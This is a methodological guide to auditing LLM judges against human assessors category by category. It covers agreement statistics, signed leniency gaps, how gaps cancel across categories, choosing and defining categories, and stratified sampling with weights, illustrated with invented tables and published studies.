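# Auditing LLM judges against human assessors, category by category

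## What an audit of an LLM judge measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. It receives an output, a prompt, and a rubric (the written criteria for grading) and returns a verdict, which may be a pass or a fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs. A human assessor grades the same outputs under the same rubric. An audit compares the two sets of verdicts to find where they differ, how often, and in which direction.

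LLM judges have spread because human grading, though good, is expensive and hard to scale, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) explains. New models also arrive every few weeks, and *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers must decide each time whether to switch. The common practice, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), is to report the share of responses that the judge marks correct. Readers will naturally take that for the share a competent person would have marked correct, but the two can differ by a good deal.

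Most users of an LLM judge check it in some way, typically with a single figure for how well its scores track a reference. Dev and colleagues think such figures, when they come from small validation sets, give limited assurance about how the judge will respond to changes in formatting, wording or length. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, add that agreement with a reference covers only one aspect of validity, since a valid evaluation also has to consider the consequences of using the scores. An audit against human assessors is limited in this second way too. It can establish whether the judge is a fair stand-in for people on certain outputs, but not whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

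### Random and systematic disagreement

Two careful people who grade several hundred answers will disagree on some of them, so some disagreement between judge and assessor is normal, and its pattern is what matters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes random error to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgments and the chance element in how a model samples its output. Random error makes a measurement less reliable but doesn't push verdicts in any consistent direction. Systematic error does, as when a model consistently scores higher than people do. A model may also misclassify certain topics or do worse on some styles of writing. Systematic error threatens the measurement's validity, and a larger sample does not fix it.

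Random error can distort an estimated relationship more than a uniform shift in scores does. In the guide's simulated regression, the true slope is 0.50. Raising every predictor score by one unit left the estimated slope at 0.49, although the scores no longer matched the intended scale. Random noise cut the slope to 0.29. Similarly, a judge that is equally generous to every output distorts the score levels but may leave comparisons between outputs mostly intact. The generosity does more harm when it varies by output category, meaning a group of outputs that share a topic, task, language, form, source or rubric criterion. In an audit, systematic disagreement therefore includes both disagreement that leans in one direction and disagreement concentrated in a category.

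The distinction also determines the remedy. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) subtracted human ratings from LLM judges' ratings on a five-point scale for each attribute. The average differences ranged from −0.144 to +0.816, and in most cases the judges were more lenient. Calibration can correct a consistent difference. For safety and relevance, the average differences were fairly small (roughly +0.18 to +0.39), but the judges' ratings tracked the human ratings poorly, and according to the paper, correcting for the difference is not enough by itself.

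Systematic disagreement may also make little difference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person regraded 521 fields of bibliographic references and agreed with the judge on 80.4% of them. One of the two patterns that drove the disagreement was that the assessor followed a guideline that counts related entry types as partial matches, and the judge did not. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones still changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

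### Disagreement and error

When an LLM judge and human assessors diverge, the cause may be a bias in the model, a bias in the people, or a difference in which neither is better, as Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. An audit still needs a fixed point, so the auditor compares the judge with a reference label, the verdict of one or more human assessors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates calculated against human labels measure agreement with the people who supplied them, and that they don't directly measure correctness. An auditor who knows the assessors' own error rates can correct for them, provided that the judge's errors and the assessors' errors are independent given the true answer. This condition is hard to meet because a fluent wrong answer can mislead both.

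An audit's estimate of a judge's leniency can depend heavily on the choice of human assessor. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether the models' replies dealt properly with the gap. Two clinicians independently graded the same 50 replies, without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. One clinician passed 52% and the other 70%. Grok 4.3, as judge, passed 66%, which is 14 points too lenient by the stricter clinician's standard and 4 points too strict by the other's, although the 4-point difference is well within sampling error. GPT-5.5 passed 84%, more than either clinician, so it was too lenient by either standard.

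Having people re-examine contested items can sometimes show whether the judge or the label was wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, and human adjudicators then decided the contested items without seeing the benchmark's labels. On JudgeBench, a test set for judges, the two judges disagreed on 69 items. The adjudicators agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of these and with JEV on one, so faulty labels do not explain the difference between the judges there. Where nobody has re-examined the items, "false" in the terms below means only "contrary to the reference label".

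### The two-by-two table

When verdicts are pass or fail, each output falls into one of four cells: the judge and the human both pass it, only the judge passes it, only the human passes it, or both fail it. Suppose an auditor has 400 answers from an AI assistant, 100 in each of four categories. Each answer has one verdict from the judge and one reference label.

| Category (invented data) | Both pass | Judge only passes | Human only passes | Both fail | Judge pass rate | Human pass rate | Signed gap (points) |
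|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 70 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 74% | 73% | +1 |
| Code | 62 | 5 | 5 | 28 | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Medical advice | 58 | 18 | 2 | 22 | 76% | 60% | +16 |
| Creative writing | 60 | 3 | 17 | 20 | 63% | 77% | −14 |
| All answers | 250 | 30 | 27 | 93 | 70% | 69.25% | +0.75 |

A false pass is an output that the judge passes but the reference label marks as a fail, and a false fail is the reverse. The medical advice category has 18 false passes and 2 false fails. Raw agreement is the share of outputs in the two cells where the verdicts match, which here is (58 + 22) / 100, or 80%.

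Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes. For medical advice it is 58 / 60, or 96.7%. Specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that the judge also fails, here 22 / 40, or 55%. The judge in this invented example therefore passes nearly all the good medical answers, but also almost half of the bad ones. Real judges can be more lopsided. Jain and colleagues found that LLMs identified valid outputs more than 96% of the time and invalid ones less than 25% of the time. Such a judge can still look reliable when most outputs are valid. If nine in ten are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% agrees with people on about 89% of outputs.

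The signed gap is the judge's pass rate minus the human pass rate on the same items. For medical advice that is 76% minus 60%, or +16 points. Outputs that both pass cancel out, so the gap also equals the 18 outputs that only the judge passed minus the 2 that only the humans passed, divided by 100. A positive gap means the judge is more lenient than the assessors, and a negative gap means it is stricter. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a real example of a stricter judge, on legal question answering. The judge and humans agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, the judge alone passed 0.9%, and the humans alone passed 10.8%, for a signed gap of −9.9 points. The judge tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but underspecified.

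A gap of zero does not mean that there is no disagreement. The invented code answers include ten disputed verdicts, five each way. The gap also depends on the outputs as well as on the judge, as a relation in Lee and colleagues makes clear:

judge's expected pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × human pass rate + (1 − specificity)

With the medical figures this gives 0.517 × 0.60 + 0.45 = 0.76, which matches the judge's pass rate. If the assistant improved until the assessors passed 93% of its medical answers, the gap would almost vanish because there would be few poor answers left, even though the judge would be no better at spotting them. Random errors do not necessarily average out either. A judge that reversed one verdict in ten, regardless of the answer, would turn a human pass rate of 70% into 66%.

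Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. Over all 400 invented answers the judge passes 70% and the assessors 69.25%. Two parties who handed out passes at those rates without reading anything would both pass 0.70 × 0.6925 of the answers and both fail 0.30 × 0.3075, and so would agree on 57.7%. They actually agree on 343 of 400, or 85.75%. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve:

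kappa = (0.8575 − 0.577) / (1 − 0.577) = 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write tools for finding faults in source code, gives the same calculation for 600 real items, with agreement of 0.9267, chance agreement of 0.5060, and a kappa of 0.852. Kappa has its own weaknesses when nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail, and like raw agreement, it doesn't show whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the human assessors.

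### How opposite gaps cancel

The bottom row of the invented table doesn't show how much the judge's results vary by category. Overall agreement is 85.75%, kappa is 0.66, and the judge's pass rate is within a point of the assessors', so someone who saw only that row would probably keep the judge. Their confidence would be about right for factual questions and code. But the judge passes 16 more answers per hundred than the assessors do on medical advice, and 14 fewer on creative writing. These two differences nearly cancel, so across all four categories the judge passes only three more answers out of 400, which is the overall difference of +0.75 percentage points.

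This judge rates medical advice as the assistant's best category, at 76%, and creative writing as its worst, at 63%. The human assessors rate creative writing best, at 77%, and medical advice worst, at 60%. A team that relied on the judge would focus on improving the stories and leave the medical answers alone, even though people reject two in five of them.

Agreement is 80% in both categories, so reporting it by category would have signaled a problem but not the direction of the errors. Dev and colleagues found something similar when they tested judges on edited records of AI agents at work, 16 altered to break the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly. Opus missed five violations and wrongly faulted one good record, while Gemini missed two and wrongly faulted four. The sample is small, and the target labels came from the test's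 design, with human review, but the results show that two judges with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions.

The cancelling also depends on the share of answers in each category. If 40% of the invented answers were medical advice, 10% were creative writing, and the rest were split equally between the other two categories, the same judge would have a pooled gap of just over +5 points.

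Real audits contain pooled figures similar to the invented ones. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge and a human assessor labelled 300 texts from medical language models by the diagnosis each text gave. They agreed on 85.0%, with a kappa of 0.72. The pooled kappa does not show that 19 of the judge's 51 positive diagnoses were false positives, that it had no false negatives, or that 15 of the 19 false positives came from verdicts based on symptoms alone. An annotator who reviewed all 1,084 such verdicts on the models' texts changed 890 from positive to negative.

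A judge can also match the human baseline (how well assessors agree with one another) and still make systematic errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people on accuracy at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, and people agreed with each other at 0.80. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors and favoured the strongest models, jointly accepting 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected.

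It is harder to find a real audit in which the judge is clearly too lenient in one category and too strict in another. Afrasyab's figures contain a borderline case. Measured against the stricter clinician, the panel of judges was about 29 points too lenient on clinical tasks and 9 points too strict on administrative and rewriting tasks. The reversal may well be chance, because the administrative and rewriting group has only eight replies, and a single changed verdict from the clinician would move its figure by more than 12 points.

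Breaking the figures down can also support the pooled result. *CheckerBench* publishes all four cells for each of its six sets of 100 items. Calculated from those cells, the judge's rate of positive verdicts differs from the human rate by between −3 and +3 points in each set. The pooled difference is a third of a point, which is a reasonably fair summary because the differences within the sets are also small. Chehbouni and colleagues list non-aggregated results among the things to ask of any evaluation that relies on an LLM judge.

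In an audit by category, the auditor first chooses the categories and draws a random sample of outputs from each, then adds a separate set of outputs on which the judge and people seem likely to disagree. Human assessors grade all of these outputs using the judge's rubric. The auditor compares the paired verdicts to measure the gaps between judge and assessors, tests whether chance could explain them, looks for their causes, and estimates how they affect scores and rankings. The auditor then publishes the findings and repeats the audit when the judge, the rubric or the outputs change.

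## Choosing the output categories

An auditor can divide the same outputs by topic or task, by language, by the system that wrote them, by the form of the answer, by how much of a conversation a grader must read, or by rubric criterion. The choice determines which gaps the auditor can see. In the invented example, dividing by topic showed gaps of +16 and −14 points. If the auditor had instead split the same 400 answers into short and long ones, with half of each topic in each group and no effect of length on the judge, both groups would have shown a gap of less than one point.

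### Topic and task

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared nine human assessors with two small LLM judges that run on local hardware, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, gave three answers to each of 100 questions, which were split evenly into five categories. The assessors and judges scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100.

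The assessors' scores rose and fell together almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of assessors (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none). Against the assessors' average, Llama reached only 0.275 and Qwen 0.340. Both were too generous, by 23 and 9.5 points on average. The results by category vary much more:

| Category (60 answers each) | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error (points) | Qwen: correlation | Qwen: average error (points) |
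|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 25.8 | 0.678 | 19.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 24.6 | 0.154 | 16.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 36.0 | 0.506 | 17.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 25.5 | 0.130 | 18.3 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 26.6 | 0.132 | 21.7 |

On mathematics, Llama's scores had almost no correlation with the assessors' scores, while Qwen's had a moderate one. Tiwari gives no margins of error by category. Under the usual approximation for 60 independent answers, Llama's correlation is between −0.23 and 0.28 and Qwen's is between 0.29 and 0.67. The true ranges are wider because three answers to one question are not independent, but the difference is probably real. On instruction following, Llama's correlation is higher than Qwen's, but the ranges overlap and the difference may be noise. Running the judges again would not have revealed these weaknesses, since Llama gave an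 answer the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases.

A high pooled figure can hide differences of this kind. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks (standard test sets). Everyone scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

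ICC = item variance / (item variance + scorer variance + residual variance)

Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the LLMs' scores, and calculated the ICC between the two averages. On the 0–5 scale, which gave the best pooled result, the ICC was 0.853.

| Benchmark | What the scorers judge | Human–LLM ICC | Average error (% of scale) | Reliability of the LLM panel |
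|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2 | 0.969 |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.891 | 9.5 | 0.957 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 13.0 | 0.963 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 10.0 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 15.7 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.517 | 8.5 | 0.632 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 11.1 | 0.944 |

The average of the six separate ICCs is only 0.72. The LLM panel's reliability shows the same pattern, at 0.944 overall but only 0.573 on summaries. Li and colleagues attribute the high pooled reliability to the benchmarks with clear-cut answers, which dominate the overall variance. The same effect may lift the pooled human–LLM figure. If item variance is 0.2 and the other two terms in the ICC formula add up to 0.2, the ICC is 0.5. If adding other kinds of item raised the item variance to 1.2, the ICC would be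 0.86, even though the scorers disagreed as much as before.

MT-Bench has the lowest ICC in the table but also the smallest average error. This can happen if most MT-Bench items deserve similar scores, because a judge can then stay close to the human average without telling better answers from worse ones. Whether MT-Bench is a problem category depends on whether the judge has to rank its answers or only score them about right, and an auditor should decide that before looking at the results. With 25 items per benchmark, the exact order in the table deserves little weight, but the gap between the top three ICCs and the bottom three is large enough to take seriously.

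### Language and community

The riddles in *CulturalRiddles* come from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. To check the two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the project compared their verdicts with native speakers' labels on 25,370 answers from 57 communities. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili in Kenya to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. These figures probably overstate the judges' agreement with native speakers, because they appear to come from a combined procedure that kept the human label wherever the two judges disagreed.

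The Swahili result could come from an unusual assessor rather than from judges that handle Swahili badly, because one person supplied the Swahili labels and nobody regraded them. In the 19 communities where a second native speaker regraded some answers, agreement between the two people ranged from a kappa of 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, so some of the variation between languages comes from the human assessors.

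Broad language groups can also hide an exception such as Swahili, which had a kappa of 0.65. An auditor might group languages by how much text they have on the web, expecting judges to do worse in those with little. The combined procedure's kappa differed only slightly between the group with the most web text (0.92) and the group with the least (0.88), and Swahili belongs to the second-highest of the four groups.

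Even a single language can be too broad a category. On average, the tested models solved 28.5% of the riddles in Simplified Chinese from China and 46.3% of the Chinese riddles from Singapore. These figures describe the models, but they matter to an audit because the signed gap depends on the human pass rate. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the invented medical example would be 31 points too lenient on the first set and 23 points too lenient on the second.

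### The system that wrote the output

People often use LLM judges to compare systems, and a gap between judges and humans that differs from system to system can distort the comparison. The *CulturalRiddles* judges were lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The Gemini judge alone accepted 24.6% and 19.8%, respectively. Requiring both judges to agree removed most of these false passes, but not the ones they shared.

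The judges did not see which model had written an answer, so they cannot have favoured a well-known model because of its name. The Gemini judge may have some preference for its own family's style, but it was almost as lenient towards GPT-5.5. Another possible cause of the leniency is resemblance to the reference answer. Each judge accepted about 58% of the human-rejected answers that looked most like the reference. If the strongest models' wrong answers tend to be near misses, that could explain why the judges were lenient towards those models. Dividing the results by system would show whose scores are inflated, even if it did not explain why.

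False passes may raise a system's score only modestly. If assessors would reject 20% of a system's answers, a judge with a false-pass rate of 9% adds a little under two points to the score, ignoring false fails. The Gemini judge's rate of 24.6% adds about five points, which is enough to reorder systems with close scores.

### The form of the answer

Form covers length, layout, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether a correct answer looks the way the grader expects. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the reference answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. A native speaker labelled *Schicksalstag der Deutschen* ("the Germans' day of fate") a different valid answer. Across *CulturalRiddles*, each judge rejected between 25% and 29% of the answers with this label, compared with about 5% of those that assessors labelled simply correct. The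 judges' instructions stated that an answer could differ from the reference and still be right.

About 6% of the responses that rules or people scored were different valid answers. A judge that rejected a quarter or slightly more of them would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 to 1.8 points. Systems that phrase things in unusual ways would lose the most.

This category has three drawbacks for an audit. First, its boundary is unclear. Native speakers often disagreed about whether an answer was "different" or just "correct", and their kappa across all 13 response types was only 0.41, even with partial credit for near matches. Second, it contains only answers that people have passed, so false passes cannot occur in it. The 25% to 29% figure is therefore a false-fail rate and does not show whether the judge is lenient or strict towards unexpected answers in general. Third, an auditor cannot identify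 these answers until someone has graded them. "Answers whose wording does not match the reference" is a more useful category, because a simple program can identify them before grading and they include both good and bad answers.

### Faults within a turn and across turns

Some faults are visible in a single reply, while others appear only when a grader compares the reply with something several messages earlier. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined this difference in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A test program generated the conversations, with five to nine customer messages in each. Human reviewers read whole conversations and recorded a problem pattern when the same fault recurred.

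In one batch, the reviewers confirmed nine patterns, and the automated evaluation caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%). In a run of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the check that decides whether the agent may ship failed none of the conversations. The batch numbers overlap, so the two counts evidently use different definitions of a catch.

Zhang and colleagues arranged the faults by how much of the conversation a grader needs to see to spot them. The system caught invented statistics and replies in the wrong language moderately often. It seldom caught items that appeared in the cart without an order, and it hardly ever caught an agent that lost track of which proposal the customer was confirming. These are rough verbal ratings, not measured rates. Wrong prices are an exception to the pattern. They appear in a single reply, but the system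 mostly missed them because a grader has to check them against the cart.

The poor catch rate reflects at least in part how the developers connected the LLM judge to the release check, so it does not establish that the judge cannot follow a conversation. The release check fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not respond or violates a fixed rule, and it does not use the judge's scores. The judge also wrote free-text notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the confirmation step or the cart, both of which require comparing messages. Nobody checked the notes against human labels, so some may be false alarms. The study gives a good reason to separate single-turn from cross-turn faults in an audit, but much weaker evidence about how well LLM judges detect either kind.

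### The rubric criterion

The ordering agent's judge scored three criteria: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised the service. Over several batches the reviewers confirmed 30 problem patterns, and 15 of them fitted none of the three criteria. Of those 15, eight concerned the agent's record of the cart and the conversation, three its safeguards (such as asking for confirmation), two its recovery from trouble, and two safety, including allergies. Of the other 15, eight concerned knowledge and tools and fitted partly under intent, and seven concerned brand voice.

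The judge had to assign its findings to the rubric's criteria, and it put 113 of the 114 notes about confirmation and the cart under brand voice. An audit that divided results by those criteria would therefore have shown a brand-voice problem. The developers might then have worked on the agent's tone while customers kept receiving wrong orders.

An ordinary comparison with human assessors can also miss ordering faults. Assessors who use the judge's rubric have nowhere to record these faults either, so they may agree perfectly with the judge about brand voice while both leave the ordering faults out. The reviewers in the ordering study found the missing half because they were not limited to the rubric. An auditor can get some of this benefit by reading a few dozen outputs before the audit, listing the faults and checking that each has a criterion. The grading form should also have a field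 for faults that the rubric does not cover.

When the rubric covers the important faults, criterion is one of the easiest ways to divide the verdicts, because a single reading of an output gives a verdict on each criterion. The division can matter, since the judges in the mental-health study described earlier were more lenient on some attributes than on others.

### How far past findings carry over

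A category that is hard for one judge may not be hard for another, so lists of "hard" categories can mislead. In Tiwari's mathematics results, two judges of similar size were compared with the same assessors on the same answers. One judge's scores were a tolerable guide to human opinion, while the other's were close to worthless. The direction of the gap between judge and human scores also varies. The legal judge in the first section was stricter than people, and most of the mental-health judges were more lenient.

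The studies are somewhat consistent. Both of Tiwari's judges did poorly on reasoning and writing, and agreement in the grading-scale study was low for summaries and open-ended answers, so open-ended quality is a sensible place to look first. But Tiwari tested only two small judges on the output of one weak model, and if nearly all the answers in a category were poor, the narrow range of human scores would by itself lower the correlation. The small average error on MT-Bench shows that whether a category looks hard can also depend on the measure used. None of these studies identifies a category that is hard for every judge or shows that a category is safe for a judge it did not test.

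Past audits are useful for drawing up candidate categories, but they cannot replace a check of the judge in use. If a team changes its judge, the old problem categories may no longer be the right ones.

### Fixing the list before grading

An auditor who searches through enough subdivisions of the data will find one with a striking gap between the judge and the human assessors. If a judge had no real gap in any of 20 categories and the auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Moving a category boundary after seeing the results has a similar effect and is harder for readers to detect. The auditor should therefore record and date the categories before comparing any verdicts.

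While choosing categories, the auditor can read outputs, user complaints, the rubric and earlier audits, but should not look at paired verdicts from the audit itself. If a pilot is necessary, its outputs should stay out of the final sample. Categories identified later can still be valuable, but the auditor needs new data to confirm them.

Each category's entry should let a stranger decide whether an output belongs there without knowing how anyone graded it. For the invented audit, the entry for medical advice might read: "The answer recommends for or against something that could affect a person's health. Include diet and medicines. Exclude general biology and fiction about illness. If the answer also contains code, count it here." The entry should also give the smallest gap that would change a decision, say 10 points, and the direction of any gap the auditors expect, with their reason.

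Two people should then apply the definitions separately to perhaps 50 outputs. If they often disagree, the definitions need work. In the ordering study, two people reviewed 80 conversations, identified the same eight defects, and agreed on whether each fault lay within one turn or across several. This is encouraging, but eight cases are few, and seven of them spanned several turns. Agreement was much lower on the 13 response types in *CulturalRiddles*, so the project used them only for description. Language and source system are easier to assign because a log usually records them.

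### How many categories a budget allows

Each extra category takes outputs from the others. The precision of a signed gap depends on the number of outputs in the category and on how often judge and assessors disagree there. When false passes and false fails are roughly balanced, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(disagreement rate / number of outputs)

A lopsided gap has a slightly smaller margin. With 400 graded outputs, divided equally, and disagreement on 20% of them, the options are:

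| Categories | Outputs in each | Margin on each gap (points) | Chance of at least one false alarm if no gap is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | ±6 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | ±9 | 19% |
| 8 | 50 | ±12 | 34% |
| 16 | 25 | ±18 | 56% |

With 16 categories, the invented judge's 16-point leniency on medical advice would not stand out from chance. The auditor can also choose the precision first and use the same formula to find how many categories the sample allows. A margin of 10 points at 20% disagreement requires 77 outputs per category, so 400 outputs are enough for five categories. If two assessors grade every output and only 400 human verdicts are available, there are enough for only two categories.

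Published audits vary a good deal in sample size. *CulturalRiddles* aimed for at least 200 labelled answers per community, which was feasible because it had volunteers in dozens of countries. Li and colleagues had 25 items per benchmark. Tiwari had 60 answers per category, but they came from only 20 questions, and more answers to the same questions add less information than new questions would.

When the list is too long, the auditor should keep the categories where a wrong verdict would do the most harm and those with a specific reason to expect a gap. The rest can go into a general group or be reported, with their wide margins of error, as leads to investigate. Merging small categories to reach a target size is risky because opposite gaps can cancel, as they do for the medical and creative answers in the invented example.

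### Outputs that belong to several categories

A medical answer in Spanish from a new model belongs to a topic, a language and a system at once. The simplest approach is to make one table for each way of dividing the outputs and count every output once in each table. The tables all describe the same outputs, so readers should not add up their gaps or treat them as independent findings.

An output may also fit two categories within a single division, such as an answer to a medical question that asks for code. The auditor can use a written rule to assign it to a main category, as Zhang and colleagues did for problems with more than one tag, so that each output is counted once. The auditor can instead count it in both categories, which suits rare but important ones, provided the report states that the categories overlap.

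The greater danger is that a gap that seems to depend on one way of dividing the outputs actually depends on another. Suppose system A wrote 80 medical answers and 20 factual ones, and system B wrote 20 medical and 80 factual. The judge is 16 points too lenient on medical answers and 1 point too lenient on factual ones, whichever system wrote them. A table by system would show a gap of +13 for A and +4 for B, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the judge favours A.

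Comparing the systems within each topic would remove the illusion, but only if each combination of system and topic has enough outputs. Two divisions with four categories each make 16 combinations, already too many for 400 outputs. An auditor should choose one or two combinations in advance, for instance medical answers by system, and collect enough outputs for those. Giving every system the same questions, where possible, prevents this confusion from the start.

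### When a classifier assigns the categories

With thousands of outputs, a person cannot sort them all by topic, so auditors use keywords or another language model. Errors in the sorting mix the categories and usually pull their gaps together. If the errors have nothing to do with the judge's mistakes, then

measured gap = purity × true gap + (1 − purity) × gap among the strays

where purity is the share of outputs in the group that really belong there, and the strays are the rest. Take the invented judge and a classifier whose medical group is 80% medical advice and 20% creative writing. The measured gap is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × (−14), or +10 instead of +16. If the creative group has the same purity and its strays are medical, its gap shrinks from −14 to −8. The difference between the two categories falls from 30 points to 18, and no increase in sample size will restore it.

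The classifier's errors may be connected to the judge's. Suppose the classifier identifies medical advice by its clinical vocabulary, and the judge is most lenient towards answers that use such vocabulary. The classifier would then miss the plainly worded answers on which the judge does better, and the measured gap would be too large. Connected errors are more likely when the same model is both classifier and judge.

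Some conclusions hold even when many items are sorted into the wrong category. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to sort the judge's notes, and 113 of 114 fell under one criterion, so a few misplaced notes would change nothing. Similar errors could change a 10-point difference between categories. For the audited sample, the best remedy is to have assessors confirm each output's category, which takes a few seconds because they must read the output anyway. They need to do this in every group, because checking only the medical group removes the outputs that don't belong there but misses the medical answers that the classifier put elsewhere.

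## Drawing a sample that supports claims about each category

The invented audit has 100 answers from each of four categories, but an assistant's real answers are rarely split evenly. Suppose the audited assistant gave 20,000 answers last month: 10,000 to factual questions (50%), 6,000 containing code (30%), 1,000 with medical advice (5%) and 3,000 pieces of creative writing (15%). The LLM judge has graded all of them, and the team can collect human verdicts on 400. How the team picks those 400 determines what it can claim about each category.

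### Simple random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, here 2%. The method needs no categories, and the sample's average is a fair estimate of the month's average. However, it would contain only about 20 medical answers, and chance could easily make that 12 or 28. People fail 40% of the medical answers, so about eight of the 20 would be human-failed. The judge's specificity on medical advice is 0.55, and with eight human-failed answers its 95% margin is

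1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 8) = 0.34

The true figure could then be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.89, so the team could not tell a judge that misses most bad medical answers from one that catches nearly all of them.

A stratified sample avoids this. The auditor sorts all 20,000 answers into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. In a sample of 100 medical answers, human assessors fail about 40, and the margin shrinks to ±0.15. The auditor must know every answer's stratum before drawing the samples, and usually gets it from a log or a classifier.

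### Inclusion probabilities and weights

An output's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample. With 100 answers from each category, it is 1% for a factual answer, 1.7% for code, 10% for medical advice and 3.3% for creative writing. The inverse is the answer's weight, the number of answers in the month's traffic that it represents: 100, 60, 10 and 30, respectively. Weights make no difference within a category, where they are all equal, but any figure for the whole traffic needs them. The same result comes from multiplying each category's rate by its share of traffic:

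agreement = 0.50 × 93% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% + 0.15 × 80% = 89.5%

signed gap = 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.05 × 16 + 0.15 × (−14) = −0.8 points

Without weights, agreement was 85.75% and the gap was +0.75 points. Weighting changes the sign of the gap because creative writing, where the judge is too strict, has three times the traffic of medical advice. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero with 400 answers, but the difference in agreement comes entirely from the mix of categories and would remain in a larger sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this estimator for human verdicts. The estimator is unbiased even when some strata receive far more than their share of the labels.

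Weighting by category size sometimes changes the overall rate only slightly, even when rates differ widely between categories. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 chatbot conversations for word patterns that suggest abuse of the assistant. An LLM judge then checked a random sample of up to 80 matches in each of eight categories. It confirmed 37.6% of the sampled matches, or 39.5% after weighting by the number of matches in each category. The confirmed share ranged from 1.3% for identity hate to 82.4% for jailbreak attempts (instructions meant to make a model drop its rules).

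An answer keeps the weight of the stratum the auditor drew it from, even if an assessor later moves it to another category. For example, a medical answer that the classifier had filed under factual questions keeps its weight of 100, ten times that of the other medical answers. A few such answers can make the medical estimate much less precise. Weights also cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being drawn. If the draw leaves out answers in Spanish or answers from the last week of the month, the sample supports no claim about them.

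### How many labels each category gets

The table shows four ways to divide the 400 human verdicts. The margins use the invented rates from the first section.

| Allocation | Factual | Code | Medical | Creative | Margin, medical gap | Margin, medical specificity | Margin, overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 | ±18 | ±34 | ±3.1 |
| Best for the overall gap | 169 | 122 | 27 | 82 | ±16 | ±30 | ±3.1 |
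| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | ±8 | ±15 | ±3.4 |
| Minimum of 77, rest to medical | 77 | 77 | 169 | 77 | ±6 | ±12 | ±3.9 |

All margins are in percentage points.

Proportional allocation suits a team that mainly wants one figure for all traffic. It needs no weights and keeps each category's sample size steady. But it draws too few items from a small category to distinguish a 16-point gap from chance.

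The second row uses Neyman allocation, the classical rule for making an overall estimate as precise as possible. Each stratum receives labels in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation, within that stratum, of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human one. Compared with proportional allocation, this rule moves some labels from factual questions to the categories with more disagreement, but the gain in precision is too small to show after rounding.

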